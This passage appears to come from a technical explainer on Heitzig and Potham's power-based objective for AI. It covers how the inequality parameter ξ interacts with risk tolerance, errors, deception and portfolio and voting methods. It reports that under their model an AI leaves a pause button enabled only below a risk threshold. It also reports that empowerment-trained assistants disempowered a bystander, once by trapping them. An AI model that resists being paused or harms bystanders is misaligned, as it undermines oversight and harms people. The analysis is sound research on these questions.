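With only one person, the sum inside P has one term. At each moment, the AI tries to keep 2^(−ηP) small, and for a person with X options this quantity equals X^(−ξη). Because ξ and η appear only as a product, doubling ξ has the same effect as doubling η.

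Let k stand for ξη, v for the number of effective options the pill adds (between 0 and 1), p for the chance at each time step that the person takes it, and γ for the AI's discount factor. The AI provides the pill if

(X^(−k) − (X + v)^(−k)) / (1 − (X + v)^(−k)) > pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ).

The left side is the benefit of having the pill as a fraction of what the person would lose in a coma. The right side is the share of the discounted future that the AI expects the person to spend in a coma. For a person with 100 options, a discount factor of 0.99 and k = 1, Heitzig and Potham find that p must be below about v divided by a million. The table gives this limit for other values, with v set to 1.

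| ξη | Highest risk per time step at which the AI provides the pill |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 50 million |
| 3 | 1 in 3.4 billion |

Raising the product from 1 to 2 cuts the tolerated risk about fiftyfold. For someone with X options the factor is roughly X/2, or about 500 for a person with 1,000 options.

The formula for the coma pill also applies to useful things that carry some danger. Suppose a car would increase a person's options from 100 to 200, but an accident could permanently reduce them to one. The AI would provide the car if the risk of an accident per time step was below about 1 in 20,000 at ξη = 1, or 1 in 1.3 million at ξη = 2. Designers who raised ξ to protect the weak from the strong could therefore also make their AI far more reluctant to let a person living alone drive.

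The product ξη also affects whether the AI lets someone pause it. In Heitzig and Potham's model of a pause button, the button gives the person an extra option, but the person loses the AI's help while it is paused. They calculate that if someone has 100 options with the AI's help and 90 without, the AI leaves the button enabled as long as the chance of a pause is below about 1 in 11 per step. If the person would have only 10 options without the AI, the limit by their equations is about 1 in 810 when ξη is 1 and 1 in 4,100 when it is 2. A higher ξ therefore makes the AI less willing to let people who depend on it heavily pause it. Few designers would expect an inequality parameter to have this effect.

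### The scaling constant

Much of this side effect comes from a choice of units. The nine axioms fix the formula for P only up to multiplication by a positive constant, λ (lambda), which Heitzig and Potham set to 1 so that P is in bits. But a single person with I bits then has a P of ξI, so at ξ = 2 someone with 3 bits has a P of 6. If λ is 1/ξ instead, P for one person equals I at every ξ. In the pill example, the quantity the AI tries to keep small then becomes X^(−η), which doesn't depend on ξ. With η at 1, the AI tolerates a risk of 1 in 990,000 whether ξ is 1, 2 or 10.

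The choice of λ does not affect how the AI ranks distributions at a given moment, because multiplying P by a positive constant leaves their order unchanged. The switching values of 3.52 and 1.28 and the effect of population size therefore stay the same.

The generalized mean, converted to bits, has a similar scale. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) calls averages of this kind "equally-distributed equivalents". *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a tutorial for health economists, recommends them because raw aversion parameters are hard to interpret. The 6.8 and 5.4 bits in the example with 100 people are such equivalents. Setting λ to 1/ξ makes P equal to the equivalent minus (log₂ n)/ξ, which is constant if the population is fixed.

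The separation also holds for dangers that would affect everyone alike. Suppose every person on Earth has 100 options, and a project would give each of them one more option but might leave everyone with only one. Raising ξ from 1 to 2 cuts the tolerated risk of this catastrophe about fiftyfold if λ is 1, but doesn't change it if λ is 1/ξ.

It no longer holds when only one person among many is at risk. Suppose a million people have 100 options each, and the AI is deciding whether to give one of them the pill. At ξ = 2 and η = 1, the AI tolerates a risk of about 1 in 50 million under either choice of λ, the same as it would for a person living alone if η were doubled. This is because a coma would leave one person with very little power in a population where everyone else has much more, and ξ determines how much that matters.

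Only the alternative order of aggregation separates the two roles completely. In that order, the AI first works out each person's prospects using η and the parameter for uncertainty, then compares people using ξ. So ξ doesn't affect whether someone should have the pill, however many other people there are. The product ξη reappears when comparing people whose power stays at different levels, but scaling each person's lifetime power by 1/η removes it.

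Setting λ to 1/ξ also changes how the AI weighs inequality between people against change over time. Suppose two people could take turns, with one having 1 bit of power and the other 2 in the first year, and the reverse in the second. Or both could have 1 bit in the first year and 2 in the second. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham considered it natural to prefer taking turns, because total power stays steady. With λ at 1 and η above 1, the AI prefers taking turns at every ξ. With λ at 1/ξ, it does so only if η is greater than ξ. Setting λ to 1/ξ seems easier to defend, since someone who cares more about inequality between people than about fluctuations should want the two to have equal power in both years.

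### How a high value amplifies errors

An AI that underestimates someone's power by d bits gives their gains and losses 2^(ξd) times the proper weight.

| Error | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | ξ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits (7% of options) | 1.07 times | 1.15 times | 2 times |
| 1 bit (half of options) | 2 times | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| 3 bits (seven eighths of options) | 8 times | 64 times | 1.1 billion times |

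A factor of two is tolerable when the AI's model of the world is already rough. At ξ = 10, an error of a tenth of a bit in measured human power produces a factor of two, and no measurement method comes close to that precision.

Random errors don't cancel out either, because an underestimate adds more weight than an equally large overestimate removes. Suppose everyone in a large population has the same power, and the AI's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The 1% of people whose power it underestimates most should receive 1% of the total weight, but they receive 5% at ξ = 1, 17% at ξ = 2, 40% at ξ = 3 and 87% at ξ = 5, so with a high ξ the AI would mainly serve people whose power it had underestimated.

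Statisticians have met the same problem with incomes. *Estimation of income inequality from grouped data* (2018) found that when Atkinson's ε is above 1, small errors in modeling the lowest incomes can bias his measure even if the model fits most of the population well. For options, every positive ξ corresponds to an ε above 1. *Debiased Machine Learning U-statistics* (2022) derives a condition on how common values near zero can be for estimates of Atkinson's measure to be reliable. The condition becomes stricter as ε rises. The paper calls infinite aversion "hard to deal with" even when the data contain no estimates. In Heitzig and Potham's revised model nobody has fewer than 1 option, so values near zero can't occur, but large errors are still possible. An AI that mistakes a person with 6 bits for one with 0 gives them 64 times the proper weight at ξ = 1, and about 10^18 times at ξ = 10.

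A high ξ also makes it harder to guarantee that the AI plans accurately. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham allow a person's options to fall below 1, and they consider adding a small constant to everyone's count to keep the calculation stable. They then derive two limits on the error from planning only a certain number of steps ahead. The tighter limit is proportional to the constant raised to the power −ξη. If the constant is 0.01 options and η is 1, raising ξ from 1 to 2 makes this limit 100 times as large. With a discount factor of 0.99, the AI would have to plan about 460 steps further ahead to offset the increase. Adding a full option to everyone's count would remove the problem, but protecting a last choice against a single winner would then require a ξ of at least 1.71.

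Errors matter most when a decision is close. In the example with 100 people, suppose the AI measures everyone correctly except the loser, whose power it underestimates by 1 bit both before and after the action. The switching value then falls from 1.28 to 1.05. If it overestimates that person's power by 1 bit instead, the switching value rises to 1.62, and an AI with a ξ of 1.5 takes an action it should have rejected. With errors of this size, there is little point in debating whether ξ should be 1.2 or 1.4.

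### The incentive to appear weak

People who know how the AI works could cause such errors on purpose. Someone who hides savings, skills or contacts to appear 2 bits weaker gets 4 times the proper weight at ξ = 1, 16 times at ξ = 2 and about a million times at ξ = 10.

Whether hiding power benefits a person depends on what the AI is deciding. Suppose it divides 10 units of a resource between two equally powerful people, and each unit is worth 1 bit. At every positive ξ, it aims to make their measured power equal, so a person who hides 2 bits gets 6 units instead of 5, whether ξ is 0.1 or 10. A high ξ makes hiding power more harmful when the AI faces a choice that it can't divide. At ξ = 1.2, it would carry out the action that helps 99 people and harms one, but it refuses if the person it would harm hides a single bit. That person has a good reason to object, but a small deception would work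 equally well for someone with a bad reason.

A similar result holds for voting in *Temporal Elections* (2024), which studies groups that choose one project per round after each person states which projects they approve of. If the rule maximizes total satisfaction by picking the most popular project in each round, nobody gains by lying. But no deterministic rule that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied person can prevent people from gaining by lying. They can hide their approval of a popular project, since the group will probably choose it anyway and they will seem less satisfied than they are. Heitzig and Potham's AI doesn't ask people what they want, so they can't tell it this particular lie, but it still has to learn from somewhere what they are able to do.

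Online, a person can also pretend to be several people. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, prove that fake identities can change any measure of inequality that satisfies the transfer principle. If two people have 10 coins each and one of them splits theirs between accounts with 9 and 1, measured inequality rises although each person still has 10 coins. The only measures that fake identities cannot affect are those that depend only on the total.

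P measures more than inequality, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose someone divides their options equally among n accounts, and the AI treats each account as a person. The AI then gives a one-bit gain to every account n^(1 + ξ) times the weight it would give a one-bit gain to the real person. With ten accounts, that is 100 times the weight at ξ = 1 and 1,000 times at ξ = 2. The advantage disappears only at ξ = −1, where the ranking depends on total options alone, which agrees with Yaish and colleagues' finding.

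An AI could check identities and rely on evidence that is hard to fake, such as public records. But people with very little power often lack documents, a fixed address or anyone to vouch for them, which makes strict checks harder for them to pass. If the AI assumed that people without evidence had average power, it would underweight the people a positive ξ is supposed to protect, by a factor that grows with ξ.

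## Experiments with learning systems

An AI that learns by trial and error makes thousands of small choices in sequence, so nobody can work out by hand at which exponents its behavior changes. Researchers can instead take many exponents, compute a policy (a complete plan for what to do in each situation) for each one, and compare the results.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use such comparisons to postpone choosing an exponent. They build a "portfolio", a small set of policies that contains, for each p from −∞ to 1, at least one policy nearly as good as the best possible. Applied to effective options, that range covers every ξ ≥ −1.

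### A few policies that cover every exponent

Suppose an AI has three policies for two people. The table shows the generalized mean of their options under each.

| Policy | Minimum | p = −1 (ξ = 1) | p = 0 (ξ = 0) | p = 1 (ξ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 4 and 4 options | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle: 3 and 12 options | 3 | 4.8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Unequal: 2 and 64 options | 2 | 3.9 | 11.3 | 33 |

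Each policy is best at some exponent. But a group whose members would all accept 75% of the best score needs only the middle and unequal policies, because the middle policy scores 3 out of a possible 4 even when policies are scored by the minimum.

Kim and colleagues' algorithm finds a set like this without trying every exponent. Designers first decide what share of the best score they insist on, which the researchers call α. The algorithm then works upward from the most egalitarian rules:

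1. It finds the best policy at p = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of people. At this exponent the generalized mean is at most 1/α times the minimum, so the same policy is good enough at every lower exponent too.
2. It searches for a higher exponent up to which that policy is still good enough.
3. It finds the best policy at that higher exponent, adds it to the set, and repeats the search until it reaches p = 1.

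The search uses the fact that a generalized mean never falls as its exponent p rises. Suppose a policy's score at exponent a is at least α times the best possible score at a higher exponent b. The policy then also achieves at least α times the best possible score at every exponent in between, because its own score is no lower there than at a, and the best possible score is no higher than at b. The algorithm begins with b = 1. Whenever the test fails, it checks the midpoint and moves either a or b there, which halves the gap.

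The algorithm does not always find the smallest possible set. With the three policies above and α = 0.75, it starts at p ≈ −2.4, where the equal policy scores 4 and the middle one scores 3.94, so it picks the equal policy first and ends up with all three.

The researchers also prove a limit on the size of the set. Each policy after the first, except possibly the last, enters only once the best possible score has risen by a factor of at least 1/√α. If the largest reward anyone can get is κ (kappa) times the smallest, the best score can't rise by more than a factor of κ in total. It follows from their proof that the set has at most about

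1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/α)

policies. The number of people doesn't appear in this formula, although a larger population makes the search slightly longer.

For effective options, κ is the ratio between the most and the fewest options anyone could have. If power can range over 20 bits, the limit is 41 policies when designers accept half the best score and about 260 when they require 90% of it. The limit also requires everyone's score to be above zero. In Heitzig and Potham's revised model, the number of effective options is always above zero, but power measured in bits can be zero.

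### Three test domains

In practice, Kim and colleagues needed far fewer policies. In their simplest test, a simulated taxi on a six-by-six grid can carry one passenger at a time and has to divide its time between four routes, some harder to serve than others.

In another simulation, an agency distributes aid to 12 groups of neighborhoods after a natural disaster. Unmet need may grow. A group's score depends on how much of its initial need the agency meets and on its share of all the aid. The researchers generated 10,000 policies from priorities such as helping the poorest first or the neediest first.

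The third test uses real data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends weekly voice messages about maternal and child health. Each week, health workers can phone only some recipients to encourage them to keep listening. The researchers simulated 12 weeks of calls for 2,100 recipients and compared 200 policies trained on reward functions that favor different groups by characteristics such as age, income and education.

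The table shows each set's score at the exponent where it does worst, as a share of the best score the researchers found there. Dashes mark sizes they don't report.

| Policies in the set | Taxi | Disaster aid | Health calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 71% | 92% |
| 2 | 61% | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 97% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 | – | 100% | 99% |
| 10 | 99% | – | – |

The taxi results don't improve steadily. A set of eight policies reached 87%, although the researchers had asked for 90%. They attribute this to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding optimal policies. The taxi also gets no reward for moving and a penalty for invalid actions, so the task doesn't meet the proof's condition that all rewards be positive.

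Picking the exponents at random and computing the best policy for each did almost as well in two of the tests. With three policies, this method reached 89% for disaster aid and 93% for health calls, but only 65% for the taxi.

The full algorithm can take a lot of computation. It took 144 searches for a best policy to build the set of ten for the taxi. A version that uses fewer searches starts with a very low exponent, tries p = 1, and then repeatedly splits the interval where its policies seem to do worst. It reached 92% with ten searches.

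The first policy from the version that needs less computation also shows how much a strong aversion to inequality would lower scores at other exponents. For disaster aid, this policy is the best one at p ≈ −24, or ξ ≈ 24 if the scores were options. It still achieved at least 88.5% of the best score at every exponent, including the one that gives the plain average. The equivalent policy achieved at least 93.8% for health calls, but only 66% for the taxi. The choice of exponent would therefore have mattered little in the health program but a good deal in the taxi company.

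A policy can achieve 90% of the best score and still severely reduce some people's power. Suppose the best policy gives a million people 64 options each. At ξ = 1, a policy that left about 1,760 of them with a single option, and everyone else with 64, would still score 90%. At ξ = 2, it could leave 57 people with a single option for the same score. Designers who want to protect individuals would need a much stricter α or a separate floor on each person's power.

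None of the three tests averages over individual people, either; they average over taxi routes, groups of neighborhoods, and reward functions. If two recipients of health messages belong to equally favored groups, and one gets every call while the other gets none, the average doesn't reflect the inequality between them.

The order of averaging also matters. In the taxi test, Kim and colleagues calculate the generalized mean for each possible run and then average the results. In the disaster and health tests, they first average each party's score over all possible outcomes. The earlier coin toss gives one person 64 options and the other 1, compared with 2 options each without the toss. Averaging over chance first gives both people 32.5 options, so the toss looks far better. Calculating the generalized mean first gives 1.97 at ξ = 1, so the toss looks slightly worse. The disaster and health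 results therefore ignore inequality that comes from luck.

### Choosing from the set

With a portfolio, people can compare outcomes instead of exponents. For the health program, Kim and colleagues chart how three policies affect people of different ages and education levels. Staff may well have an opinion about whether older women should get more calls, even if they have none about whether p should be −1 or −2.

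But whoever picks the policy still decides how much inequality matters. In the example with two people, the one who would get 64 options has an obvious reason to pick the unequal policy. Kim and colleagues expect the organization's decision-makers to choose, without the participation of the women who would or wouldn't get the calls. One safeguard would be to show choosers how many people would end up with each amount, without identifying those people. That would also hide differences between age groups that the health staff might care about, so designers would have to decide whether those differences are legitimate reasons for preferring a policy.

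A set of policies doesn't settle a real conflict. In the earlier example, an action gave 99 people 2 more bits each and cut one person from 6 bits to 1. Any set that guarantees more than about a quarter of the best score at every exponent has to include both a policy that takes the action and one that refuses it. Choosing between them is the same decision as choosing ξ.

Portfolios look more useful for finding out when agreement is unnecessary. If a single policy is good enough at every ξ that anyone involved finds plausible, the AI can follow it. If the portfolio contains several policies, the AI can ask the people involved. Designers could also shorten the portfolio by agreeing to cover only a limited range of ξ, such as 0.5 to 2. This approach works best for plans that people can review in advance, like a 12-week calling program. An AI that makes new decisions every minute would have to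 ask about general rules, and people would again have to judge trade-offs in the abstract.

### Voting rules for different exponents

The people affected could vote on the policies, but the best voting rule also depends on the exponent. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) study elections in which each voter ranks the alternatives and a rule turns the ranks into points. Plurality gives one point to each voter's first choice, veto gives one point to every alternative except the voter's last, and the Borda rule lowers the points by equal steps from first to last.

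Armstrong and Mattei ask how many points each rank on a ballot should receive to maximize the expected generalized mean, with exponent p, of the voters' utilities. They assume that voters' utilities are independent of one another and that no alternative is expected to be more popular than another. If there are many voters, the best number of points for a given rank is the average of (U^p − 1)/p, where U is the utility a voter gets from the alternative they put at that rank. At p = 0, it is the average of ln U.

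Suppose each voter would have 64 options under their favorite of three policies, 8 under the next and 2 under the last. If first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, the formula gives these points for second place:

| p | ξ | Points for second place |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| −5 | 5 | 0.999 |

The best rule is close to plurality at high exponents and close to veto at low ones, and the difference can decide an election. Suppose 60 voters rank the policies A, B, C and 40 rank them C, B, A. Policy A gets 60 points, C gets 40, and B gets 100 times the points for second place. B wins if second place is worth more than 0.6 points, which happens when ξ is above about 0.48. Under A, 60 people have 64 options and 40 have 2, while under B everyone has 8. A group that adopted plurality because it was familiar would in effect have chosen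 a low ξ.

In simulations with 100 voters and 20 alternatives, Armstrong and Mattei found that each of the standard rules did significantly worse than the best rule for at least some exponents. The exception was Borda in one setting, where voters and alternatives were random points in a cube and voters preferred alternatives close to them. In that setting, Borda did about as well at every exponent as the best point values they could find. If people's interests are structured this way, a group could vote using Borda without first agreeing on p.

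Another way to avoid the question is to draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice. If voters are independent, this is the best rule at every exponent among those that pick a winner at random with chances proportional to points. The voter whose ballot is drawn does best with their first choice, and for everyone else that policy is on average as good as any other. Voters also have no reason to misrepresent their preferences. But this rule produced much lower welfare than the best rules without randomness, and in the example it would never adopt B, the only policy that leaves everybody with more than 2 options.

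These results are hard to apply to power. Armstrong and Mattei concede that assuming independence between voters is unrealistic. The assumption is especially unrealistic for power, since one person may have 64 options because another has 2. Voters might also rank policies by what they currently want, whereas Heitzig and Potham's measure counts everything a person could attain.

### Language models and groups that disagree

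Developers who train a language model on human feedback face the same problem when the people giving feedback want different things. Kim and colleagues cite three methods from 2024. One maximizes Nash welfare (p = 0), another maximizes the minimum, and the third uses α-fairness, a family of rules from network engineering. Its α is the same as Atkinson's ε and is unrelated to the α of a portfolio. Researchers typically fix the rule in advance and train a single policy, so their work seldom shows how a model's behavior changes with the exponent.

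Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues developed the minimum-based method, MaxMin-RLHF, which estimates what different groups want and trains the model to satisfy the least satisfied group. They reported that, compared with ordinary training, it raised the rate at which minority groups preferred the model's answers by over 33% without making the majority worse off. Because the majority lost nothing, the result is stronger evidence for taking the minority into account at all than for using the minimum instead of, say, p = −1.

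The scores are also a weak basis for comparing groups. Developers usually fit them to people's choices between pairs of answers. These choices reveal only differences in score, not the levels that determine which group is least satisfied.

Other researchers simply ask models to divide things and measure how they do it. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna found that the models they tested often divided resources differently from people, and failed to use money to even out unequal shares. Some models behaved very differently when they chose from a menu of divisions instead of proposing their own. An exponent inferred from a model's answers might therefore depend on the question's format, as it did in the surveys of people.

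The outcomes in both kinds of study differ from power, because a gain in power for one person can itself cause another's loss. One person's satisfaction with an answer rarely limits what another person can do, and someone who receives a share of money in these tests can't use it to restrict anyone else.

### Tests on power itself

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment is the closest to their own proposal. A robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, whose goal lay behind a locked door. The robot first learned how the person would act to reach each open cell, since any of them could be the goal. It then learned its own policy by trying to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without learning which cell the person wanted to reach.

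The experiment shows that a robot can learn to help usefully from this objective. It can't test the choice of ξ = 1, because with one person only the product ξη matters. The researchers used ξ = 1 and η = 1.1, but ξ = 0.1 and η = 11 would have given the robot the same objective. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating their measures at larger scale and testing the approach.

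With several people, each person's power can depend on what the others do, which complicates a portfolio for power. The limit on the portfolio's size still holds, because Kim and colleagues' proof requires only that each policy give everyone a positive score within a known range. Finding the best policy for a given exponent is harder. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a given action in a given situation always earns the same reward, but a person's power also depends on what the AI will do later, so the rewards shift while the AI is learning. Heitzig and Potham warned in 2025 that learning might not converge for this reason.

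Existing experiments with two people use empowerment instead of individual power. In a paper first titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang and colleagues studied a user and a bystander, training assistants on four measures of the user's influence or choice. One measure counts the states the user can reach in a given number of steps, so it is fairly similar to effective options. All four measures led the assistant to disempower the bystander on each of the four example layouts they examined closely.

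In one of these layouts, the assistant pushed a box into a hallway and shut the bystander in. The user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box. Designers could prevent this harm at any value of ξ just by including the bystander in the objective, because stepping aside is better for the bystander and no worse for the user.

Other cases involve a real conflict. In one, using the plain sum helped the bystander but hurt the user. The experiments included no other way of combining the two people's empowerment, so the results cover only ξ = 0.

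A higher ξ would not necessarily have protected the bystander better, because it favors the bystander only when the bystander has less empowerment than the user. The 110 layouts in that test differ only in where the key and the goal are, and the user starts out trapped, with less empowerment than the bystander, so a positive ξ would at first give the user more weight. Suppose an action raises the user from 1 bit to 2.5 and lowers the bystander from 3 bits to 1.4. Total empowerment falls from 4 bits to 3.9, so an assistant that maximizes the total would reject the action. At ξ = 1, the assistant would accept it, because the sum inside P, where lower is better, falls from 0.63 to 0.56.

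Researchers could test this with little compute, using the code that Yang and colleagues have published. Training one assistant on one layout takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, so training with five values of ξ on all 110 layouts would take roughly 28 hours. Half the layouts should start with the bystander as the weaker person, and some should offer the assistant a choice between helping one person a lot and several people a little. Replacing empowerment with individual power would take longer, because the assistant would first have to learn how each person pursues each goal.

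Larger worlds need faster ways to estimate power. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) treats empowerment as the number of skills an agent can carry out from its current state, and trains agents to reach states that are good starting points for many skills. In Crafter, a simulated survival game, one of the behaviors that emerged was building a house. These agents increase their own empowerment, so the method would need to be adapted before an AI could use it to compare several people's power.
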